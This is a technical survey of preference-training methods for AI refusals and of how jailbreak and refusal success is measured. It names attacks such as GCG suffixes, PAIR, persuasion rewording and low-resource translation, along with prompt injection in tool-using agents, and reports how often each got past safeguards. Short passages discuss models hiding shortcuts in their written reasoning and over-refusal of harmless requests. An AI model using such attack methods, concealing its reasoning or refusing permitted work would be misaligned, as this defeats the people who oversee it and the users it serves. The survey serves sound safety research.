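When answers have many tokens, the hidden embeddings along each answer matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a score from them, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_{k}\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'}\mathbf{h}_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k}\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed embeddings, minus the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement.

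The derivation treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, and it describes only the change at a given moment. It also replaces a set of coefficients between −2 and 2 with 1, because most of them were positive in practice.

The score still predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the scores in a set, the more probability the preferred answers lost, without exception, and in the sets with low scores the preferred answers gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one answer into the other and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. So two answers can be worded differently and still cause displacement in a particular model.

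### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then studied safety training, using Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

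DPO on these pairs made both models refuse less. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on test prompts. The common trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this result, because the researchers were training the models only to refuse.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO had to make one refusal less likely and the other more likely. Because the model represented the two in almost the same way, probability moved away from both, as it had with "No" and "Never", and some of it went to answers that complied. Picking the winner at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of the refusals was not the cause.

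When the researchers trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates fell in both cases. The drop is less surprising for pairs of non-refusals, because even the preferred response answers an unsafe request.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting the score for answer length. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rates dropped again.
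- They added a supervised term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. This prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
- They replaced the model's own answers with answers from a varied set of models, labelled by people. The preferred answers then gained probability and refusal rates did not drop.

Filtering worked better than the supervised term but discarded at least 85% of the data, which might be too much for a developer with few pairs. Razin and colleagues point out that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction-following, and they don't claim that it always backfires like this. The risk seems highest when someone continues to train an already cautious model on its own answers, a common way to improve a model over several rounds.

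### Training refusal and unlearning separately

Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2025) go further than adding a supervised term. They object to the fading weight in DPO's gradient. In the example at the start of this section, the weight has fallen to 0.002, so DPO has almost stopped raising the probability of a refusal that the model gives 1% of the time.

Dual-objective optimisation gives the refusal and the harmful answer separate terms in the loss. The refusal term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that training places the beginning of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model also learns to break off a harmful answer it has already started. A refined version gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing.

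The other term is negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method for making a model unlearn something. NPO is what remains of DPO without the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\right]$$

A simpler way to unlearn an answer would be to keep lowering its log probability at full strength. But a log probability can fall forever, so this would go on changing the network's shared weights long after the answer had become practically impossible. The gradient of NPO has a weight that prevents this:

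$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[2\,\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

The weight starts at 1. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls to 0.54 once the harmful answer has become $e^{10}$ times less likely, and to 0.013 once it has become $e^{50}$ times less likely. This fading is useful because making a very rare answer even rarer has little benefit. NPO alone doesn't specify which answers should replace the harmful one, so the refusal term does this.

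DPO may hide harmful behaviour without removing it, which is one reason to include unlearning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers research on the internals of trained models that supports this possibility and links it to jailbreaks.

In tests, the combined method made models more robust to attackers who write the start of the model's answer, add optimised text to the request, or spread the request over several turns. Zhao and colleagues found gains on requests that resembled the training data and on others that did not. The refusal term trains on almost exactly the situation where an attacker writes the start of the answer, so the gains against the other two kinds of attack are better evidence that the training generalises.

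### Safety variants of DPO

Other researchers have kept DPO's comparison of two answers and changed how the loss treats it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from a problem in the data. In PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 30,000 pairs, the preferred answer is the more helpful one, and it may be unsafe. Each answer also has a label for safety, and SafeDPO uses these labels to rearrange the pairs:

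- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other one is safe, they swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

For each pair of a safe and an unsafe answer, SafeDPO then replaces the loss $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$ with $-\log\sigma(m_\theta-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a fixed safety margin. The weight on the pair becomes $\sigma(\Delta-m_\theta)$, which shrinks much later than the weight in DPO. With $\Delta=5$, it starts at 0.993 instead of 0.5 and is still 0.5 when the reward margin $m_\theta$ reaches 5.

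Rearranging the pairs mattered more than the margin. SafeDPO produced few unsafe answers even with $\Delta=0$, while adding the margin to ordinary DPO was less effective. On the 200 unsafe prompts of the XSTest benchmark, DPO with the original helpfulness labels gave harmless answers 14.5% of the time. DPO trained without the pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe did so 26.5% of the time, and SafeDPO 100%. But SafeDPO also refused 12.4% of the benchmark's safe prompts, fully or in part, compared with 4% or less for the other methods. These prompts include innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

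Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that using a single margin can produce a model that is safe on average but still relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. Cat-DPO therefore gives each category its own margin, which adapts during training.

The KL penalty makes a harmful answer hard to get rid of if the reference model often gives it. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) proposes a method called E-DPO to address this. For harmful prompts, E-DPO adds a request to follow ethical standards when computing the reference probabilities, while the model in training still sees the original prompt. In the earlier example of an unwanted word with $\beta=1$, if such a request lowered the reference probability from 90% to 30%, the optimal probability would fall from 5.7% to 0.3%.

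In the loss, E-DPO's added request acts as a margin of the same form as SafeDPO's. If the request makes the reference model favour the safe answer more strongly, E-DPO reduces $m_\theta$ by $\beta$ times the change in the log odds. The margin's size then depends on the pair, and no one has to choose it by hand.

Su and colleagues tested E-DPO with eleven types of prompt from HarmBench: ten kinds of attack and the plain harmful request. The average attack success rate was 44.47% before preference training, 42.00% after DPO and 36.95% after E-DPO. Although DPO lowered the average slightly, five of the eleven types succeeded more often after DPO than before it. E-DPO did better than DPO on all eleven, but more than a third of the attempts still succeeded. On 100 prompts from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the corresponding averages were 40.09%, 28.40% and 20.89%.

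*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the logistic function in SafeDPO's loss. It shows that SafeDPO belongs to a family of losses that have the same optimum in theory but weight the pairs differently during training. The weight on a pair can't exceed 1 in SafeDPO, but in the preferred version of BSO it can grow far larger when the model still strongly favours an unsafe answer. On two small models, this gave a better combination of safety and helpfulness than SafeDPO, but only within a narrow range of settings. Too much extra weight made both safety and helpfulness collapse.

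SafeDPO, E-DPO and BSO change the size of DPO's gradient on a given pair of answers, but not its direction. The gradient still points towards the preferred answer and away from the dispreferred one in the same proportions, so likelihood displacement remains possible. SafeDPO also keeps pairs in which both answers are safe, which could include the pairs of similar refusals that caused this problem in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

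Balanced DPO (B-DPO), described in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), changes the relative weight of the preferred and rejected answers. It uses mutual information to estimate how strongly each answer depends on the prompt. Mutual information here is the drop in the model's uncertainty about the next token when it is given the prompt. B-DPO multiplies the two log ratios in the reward margin by weights that add up to 2, with the smaller weight on the answer that has the higher mutual information. If one answer has twice the mutual information of the other, its weight is about 0.52 and the other's is about 1.48.

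Their motivation is an experiment in which they split 20,000 pairs into a half where the two answers had similar mutual information and a half where it differed. DPO reached larger reward margins on the second half but produced less safe models. A growing margin during training is therefore an unreliable sign of safety, as likelihood displacement would also suggest.

The same researchers attacked several variants. The table shows how often Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a safe answer. GCG uses gradients to find text that makes a model comply, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure.

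| Training | Plain harmful requests | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 77.0% | 32% |
| DPO | 70.3% | 65.3% | 72% |
| SafeDPO | 72.2% | 46.7% | 78% |
| B-DPO | 73.5% | 81.8% | 80% |

DPO and SafeDPO made this model much safer against plain requests and PAIR, but less safe against GCG. Both made Vicuna-7B, another open model, safer against GCG, so the effect depends on the model. The PAIR test used only 50 requests, and B-DPO's lead over SafeDPO is a single request.

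These tests are weak evidence of how the methods would hold up against a determined attacker. The main experiments on SafeDPO and BSO used ordinary prompts and no jailbreaks. In the B-DPO experiments, GCG was a static attack that reused text from elsewhere. PAIR adjusted to the model under test, but it was a stock algorithm limited to 20 attempts per request. E-DPO also faced only stock attacks from HarmBench. None of these attacks was adaptive in Nasr and colleagues' sense.

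### A penalty on written reasoning

Reinforcement learning could also make a behaviour less visible without reducing it. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, so a fall in mentions would not show that the model had taken fewer. This problem would come from what the penalty measures, not from DPO's comparison of two answers.

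## How are refusal and defence success measured?

A model's score on a refusal test can improve without the model becoming safer, because the score also depends on the prompts, the number of attempts the attacker gets and the judge. The judge is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether an answer counts as unwanted. In one recent experiment, changing only the judge lowered the measured attack success rate from 96% to 3%.

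### Refusal rate, DSR and ASR

Suppose a tester gives a system $n$ prompts and gets one answer to each. The refusal rate is the share of answers that decline the request:

$$\mathrm{RR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(x_i,y_i)$$

Here $R(x_i,y_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels answer $y_i$ a refusal of prompt $x_i$, and 0 otherwise. A high refusal rate is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones.

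The defence success rate (DSR) is the share of prompts on which the system avoids the unwanted outputs, whether or not it refuses. Kim and colleagues define it for a particular attack $A$, which supplies the prompts:

$$\mathrm{DSR}_A=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim A}\big[L(x)\notin\mathcal{D}^*\big]$$

$L(x)$ is the system's answer to prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{D}^*$ is the set of unwanted outputs.

The attack success rate (ASR) measures the same contest from the attacker's side. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for one harmful goal $q$ and $N$ prompts that try to achieve it:

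$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(q,y_i)$$

The judge's verdict $J(q,y_i)$ is 1 if the answer achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The ASR and the DSR add up to one when they are computed from the same answers with the same judge.

The refusal rate and the DSR can differ widely. In the earlier colour example, the model defended successfully without refusing anything. A model that replies to a harmful request with gibberish has not refused either, though it has given the attacker nothing useful.

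### Why the DSR under one attack is only an upper bound

An attacker can choose the method, so a defence is only as strong as its result against the best attack:

$$\min_A \mathrm{DSR}_A\ \le\ \mathrm{DSR}_{A'}\quad\text{for every attack } A'$$

Testing against one attack $A'$ gives the right-hand side. The left-hand side could be much lower.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested four attacks on Llama-2-7B, using 100 harmful goals. PAIR and a popular handwritten jailbreak never succeeded, GCG succeeded on 3% of the goals, and an attack combining a hand-tuned prompt with random search succeeded on 90%. Testing only the first three would have given a DSR of at least 97%, although the model could resist attack on at most 10% of the goals. Averaging over all four attacks gives an ASR of 23%, which also understates what a competent attacker could do.

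Chao and colleagues tested defences by reusing prompts that had worked on the undefended models. They point out that this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate, because an attacker who knew about the defence could look for better prompts. When Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences adaptively, success rates rose sharply for most.

Trying several different attacks tightens the bound. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. No attack worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

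### What the benchmarks count

A benchmark supplies a fixed set of requests and a rule for success. Four benchmarks in common use have rather different rules.

| Benchmark | Requests | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them with an image | A clear attempt at the behaviour, even if the content is wrong |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics | An objectionable answer to a harmful request and, separately, a refusal of a harmless one |
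| SORRY-Bench | 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories | Substantial content that helps with the request |
| StrongREJECT | 313 forbidden requests | How specific and convincing the answer is, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

HarmBench counts malware as a successful attack even if the code wouldn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its skill. Otherwise, a model could look safe merely because it was bad at programming. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, however, HarmBench checks whether the real text appears in the answer, and success rates are lower for these requests.

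JailbreakBench also stores the attack prompts and records how many queries each attack made to the model. On Llama-2, the random-search attack needed an average of 25 queries per goal, not counting the work of preparing its template, whereas GCG used 256,000.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) designed *SORRY-Bench* to cover 44 categories of request evenly, because ten earlier datasets had over three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. It reports the fulfilment rate, the share of requests that the model helps with. For some categories, whether a model should help is a matter of policy. Most models gave legal advice, for example, while Gemini-1.5-Flash declined every request for it. A high fulfilment rate may therefore reflect a developer's decision to allow something, so the rates by category are more informative than the overall rate.

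Xie and colleagues also reworded each request in 20 ways. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the original requests but 95% when they were reworded using one persuasion technique. Mistral-7B fulfilled 67% of the originals but none of those written in a simple cipher, because it couldn't read them. SORRY-Bench counts any response that doesn't give substantial help as a refusal, so the model looked perfectly safe on these requests.

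### Keywords, classifiers and rubrics

The simplest judge only checks whether an answer contains a stock refusal phrase. This is fast and easy to reproduce, but besides the errors described earlier, the result can depend on details unrelated to safety. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum answer length could change the ASR by up to 30%, presumably because a longer answer is more likely to contain one of the phrases.

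A trained classifier learns from answers that people have labelled. HarmBench's classifier is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B. Before accepting a classifier, HarmBench tested candidates on three kinds of answer that are hard to classify: a refusal that turns into compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and an answer to a different harmful request. Many classifiers from earlier work failed these tests.

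A rubric-based judge is a language model with written marking instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ask the judge model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling those two marks to run from 0 to 1, they compute

$$\mathrm{score}=(1-\mathrm{refused})\times\frac{\mathrm{specific}+\mathrm{convincing}}{2}$$

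An answer marked 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $(1+0.5)/2=0.75$. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with the lowest mark for both qualities.

Three teams compared judges with human labels. In the table, kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. The last column is the judge's average score minus the average human score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

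| Judge | Agreement, Chao and colleagues | Kappa × 100, Xie and colleagues | Average error, Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 37.3 | +0.484 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 52.5 | +0.013 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-4o with instructions | 90.3% | 78.9 | not comparable |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on human labels | not tested | 81.0 | not tested |
| StrongREJECT rubric with GPT-4o-mini | not tested | not tested | +0.012 |

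Keyword matching did badly in all three comparisons. In the StrongREJECT test, its ranking of the jailbreaks even correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). The HarmBench classifier's results varied more, so a judge's accuracy on one set of answers may not carry over to another. The classifier's average error was tiny in one test, but in Chao and colleagues' test it wrongly flagged 26.8% of the answers that the experts considered acceptable. Many of these false alarms came from harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, which made up a third of that test.

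Two judges can also make opposite errors. On Chao and colleagues' examples, the check for refusal phrases flagged 64.2% of the acceptable answers as harmful and missed 9.1% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard, a model trained to screen conversations, flagged only 9.0% of the acceptable answers but missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. The three experts in that study agreed about 95% of the time, so human judgement isn't a perfect standard either.

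A small model can be a good enough judge if it is trained for the task. After training on 2,640 human labels, Xie and colleagues' small Mistral model did slightly better than GPT-4o, and it judged the whole benchmark in about 11 seconds, while GPT-4o took more than four minutes. Without such training, some small models judged very poorly because their own safety training made them react to the unsafe request and decline to give a verdict.

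Keyword matching performs poorly partly because attacks can damage the answers they obtain. Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that refusals played no part. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

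*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, which gave 150 combinations of request and model per attack. They used three judges: a check for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions.

Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 144 of the 150 cases (96.0%) when judged by refusal phrases, 94 (62.7%) by the classifier and 4 (2.7%) by the rubric. It ranked first among the eight attacks on the first two measures and last on the third. Of the 50 Vicuna answers the researchers examined, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no apology but also gave no help.

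The rubric did not always count the fewest successes. An attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story succeeded in none of the 150 cases according to the classifier but in 37.3% according to the rubric. Either judge could be wrong about those stories, and settling this would require human labels for the individual answers. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy as a judge, and two of the attacks also used it to write or select prompts.

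### How judge errors change a rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. If the judge detects a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the failures, the expected reported rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Take a well-defended system with a true rate of 1%, and a judge that detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The reported rate is

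$$0.90\times0.01+0.05\times0.99=0.0585$$

or about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. Only 15% of the flagged answers are real successes. With this judge, a system that never failed would still get a reported ASR of 5%.

If the tester knows both error rates, they can reverse the formula to recover the true 1%. But small errors in those rates can change the result considerably. If the judge's false positive rate were really 4%, a reported 5.85% would mean a true rate of about 2.2%. For systems that rarely fail, it may be more practical to have people check every flagged answer, plus a sample of the others to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

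### Attempts and repeated sampling

Many papers count a goal as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds. With $n$ goals and up to $K$ attempts at each, the ASR becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t\le K}J(q_i,y_{it})$$

where $y_{it}$ is the answer to attempt $t$ at goal $q_i$. This is a percentage of goals, not of answers, and it can only stay the same or rise as $K$ grows.

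If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p=0.01$, this is $1-0.99^{90}\approx0.60$ after 90 attempts and about 0.98 after 400, even though the attack has not improved. Real attempts often aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts, and some goals may stay out of reach however often the attacker tries.

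The average attack success rate (ASR) per attempt doesn't determine the ASR over many attempts. Suppose one model always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while another complies with every harmful request 20% of the time. Both have an ASR of 20% with one attempt. After 50 attempts per request, the first model's ASR is still 20%, while the second's is practically 100%.

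Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observed something similar in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) when they varied the sampling temperature of Llama 2. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. The ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The ASR over 49 answers rose clearly, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

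Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed answers as successes. If these errors are independent, 50 attempts per goal produce at least one false success on 39.5% of goals, even if the model never complies. A judge that is accurate enough for scoring single answers can therefore be too inaccurate when one success in 50 attempts is enough to count.

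Both effects could have influenced another of their experiments, in which they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B without a jailbreak, 100 times each, at their software's default temperature of 0.8. In their main test, with one answer per request, the ASR for these plain requests was 0% according to all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% according to the refusal phrases, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the rubric. The 100% means only that each request got at least one answer without a stock refusal, and some of those answers were incoherent. An informal manual check found a real success for about 42% of the requests. The check followed no fixed criteria, but it suggests that much of the rise was genuine, in line with the results from the far larger samples that Angell and colleagues took from newer models.

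The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers per goal, while the science-fiction attack scored 32% with one answer. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five answers, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the science-fiction attack 66%. They also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole difference.

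### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) don't support the conclusions drawn from them. An ASR estimates an underlying probability, as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. By their criteria, a comparison of two ASRs is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR is a sound estimate of its probability (measurement validity).

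Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a comparison by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues' method, which varies the sampling settings, had an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG. But their method drew 8 answers per request under each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to select the best of the 392, while GCG got one answer per request. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

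Repeating a plain request many times can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent them unchanged to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. When a request counted as a success if any of its 50 answers succeeded, the ASR was 83%. The best jailbreak in that comparison had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, though with a slightly different judge. They conclude that anyone who reports the best of $K$ attempts for a new jailbreak should show that it beats the best of $K$ attempts at the plain request.

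Harmless requests in a test set can make the ASR invalid, because answering them raises it but is little evidence about safety. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The models in the original comparison answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 without any jailbreak.

It can also fail because of the judge, even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Suppose attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each:

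| | Successes detected | Failures wrongly flagged | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that their judges often mistook one kind of refusal by Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

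These objections don't apply to every use of attacks. A single confirmed jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, without the need for a percentage. The objections are also weaker when one team tests both systems with the same requests, budget and judge, and checks the judge's errors on each system separately. Standard benchmarks can help with this but don't remove the problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a recent attempt at standardisation that uses paired tests, acknowledges that choices outside the attacks can still influence the results.

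### What a test with no failures proves

Kim and colleagues tested their models on 285 ordinary questions about purple things, and a model that never used the word had a DSR of 100%. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 285 independent prompts would be $(1-p)^{285}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/285}\approx0.0105$$

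The bound is about 1%, and $3/n$ is a good approximation for large $n$. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

Like the earlier bound for 300 prompts, this one applies only to prompts from the same source. The prompts must also be independent, but many datasets contain near-duplicates. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 prompts. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others, so they provide less evidence than 24 unrelated requests would.

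Sampling error matters for mid-range scores too. Souly and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, their 313 prompts estimate an average score to within 0.046 with 90% confidence. With 50 requests, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the 95% margin around a rate of 50% is about 14 percentage points either way. A difference such as 96.0% against 2.7% is far too large to be sampling error, but a ten-point gap between two attacks might be. Repeating each of the 50 requests 100 times improves the estimate for those requests, but not for others.

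### Over-refusal and usefulness

A system that answers every prompt with "I don't know" has a DSR of 100% under any attack. Kim and colleagues call such a system perfectly safe but useless. A test of only harmful requests cannot distinguish it from a good defence.

Over-refusal tests measure one part of this problem, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, which a well-calibrated model should answer, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. A model that refuses whenever a prompt contains an alarming word such as "kill" would do well on the unsafe prompts but badly on the safe ones.

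JailbreakBench's harmless requests serve the same purpose. For example, the benchmark pairs a request for a business model for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused only 9%. In the same study, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna 69% of the time and never against Llama-2. Some of Llama-2's apparent robustness may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse requests on sensitive topics. Chao and colleagues consider some of the harmless requests borderline, so the ideal refusal rate might not be exactly zero.

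A model can also fail at harmless tasks without refusing them. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses simulated tools for banking, travel and office work while an attacker hides instructions in what the tools return. Without any defence, Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 0%, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. In one task, the user asked it to read a file and follow the instructions inside. The model wrote a plan instead of the structured command the tools required, so no tool ran, and it then gave a plausible answer about a rent increase. A model that can't operate the tools can't carry out the attacker's instructions either. Chen and colleagues left this model out of their main comparison, along with a version that its developers had trained to resist injections, which also completed only 2 of the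 40 tasks.

The same pattern appeared when they combined four defences around a more capable model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. The combination had an ASR of 0% but completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, compared with 32 for the undefended model. A combination of two defences had an ASR of 0.4% and completed 31. Both combinations had an ASR of 8% against attacks designed for them, so using four defences gave no better protection against such attacks.

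Usefulness therefore has to be measured on the same system, with the same settings, as safety. The number of tasks also matters. If an event never occurs in 40 runs, Chen and colleagues give a 95% upper bound of 8.8% on its probability, using a slightly more cautious formula than the one above.

### What a reported score must state

Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both recommend fuller reporting. Combining their advice with the points above, a refusal rate, DSR or ASR should come with:

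- the source and number of the prompts, and the policy that makes them harmful
- the definition of success, such as a missing refusal, a clear attempt or useful help
- the judge, and its error rates against human labels for each system and attack
- the number of attempts per goal, whether the percentage counts answers or goals, and the result of repeating the plain request equally often
- the attacker's access, computing budget and knowledge of the defence
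- the model's settings, including temperature and maximum answer length
- a confidence interval, or an upper bound if there were no failures
- the refusal rate on harmless requests and the performance on ordinary tasks

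## What happened when the only forbidden output was one word?

A ban on a single word avoids most of these measurement problems, because a program can check an answer by searching it for the word. Kim and colleagues banned the word "purple" and called their experiment the Purple Problem. The ban covered only the spellings "purple" and "Purple", and the same search could also label the training data without errors.

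### The questions and the training

ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions on 17 themes, from science to fairy tales. The researchers used 2,841 for training, 426 for choosing settings (the validation set) and 285 for the final test. The questions contain the word "purple" because including it was the most reliable way to get models to use it in their answers. Llama-IT, one of the models, used the word in over 80% of its answers to these questions, but in only about half of its answers to questions that described the colour without naming it.

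The experiment used three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-IT (a version of the first Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions), Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. For DPO, ChatGPT wrote two answers to every question, a preferred one without the word and a dispreferred one with it. For a question about popular purple fruits, the preferred answer is "Eggplants" and the dispreferred one is "Purple grapes". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of these answers are shaped more by the need to avoid or include the word than by the question.

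For PPO, Kim and colleagues replaced the usual reward model with a rule that gave 5 to answers without the word and 0 to all others. With the same rewards and $\beta=1$, the optimum in the earlier worked example was a 5.7% chance of the word, or a DSR of about 94%. When they trained Llama-IT with a KL penalty of that strength, its DSR on the validation questions was between 25.1% and 37.6%, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If their software weighted the reward and the penalty as in that example, the training ended far from the optimum. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the DSR was at least 97.9%.

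DPO was just as sensitive to its settings. At the lowest learning rate, Vicuna's DSR was 89.2% with $\beta=1$ but only 20.2% with $\beta=10$. With $\beta=10$, changing the odds between the two answers by a factor of only about 1.6 produces a reward margin of 5, where the loss is close to zero. With a learning rate 30 times higher, Vicuna's DSR reached 100% at every value of $\beta$, presumably because the larger updates overshot the point where the loss nears zero.

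Kim and colleagues looked for the settings that gave the strongest defence and discarded models that had degenerated into gibberish or gave the same output every time. PPO produced more of these failures, often blank answers. The reward rule detected the forbidden word perfectly but didn't measure the quality of the answer, so a blank answer earned the full reward of 5.

### The first attack

All three DPO models avoided the word on every test question. Attackers with white-box access then used GCG to search for a suffix, a string of tokens to put after the question. They optimised one suffix on ten training questions until the model began its answers with "Purple", then added it to the test questions. The table shows the DSR before and after the attack.

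| Model | Untrained, ordinary questions | PPO, ordinary questions | DPO, ordinary questions | PPO, with suffix | DPO, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 11.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Vicuna | 10.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-chat | 15.1% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The two tests used the same questions and differed only in the added text. In the best case for the defender, 10 of the 285 answers avoided the word. With the suffix, every trained model used the word more often than its untrained version had on ordinary questions.

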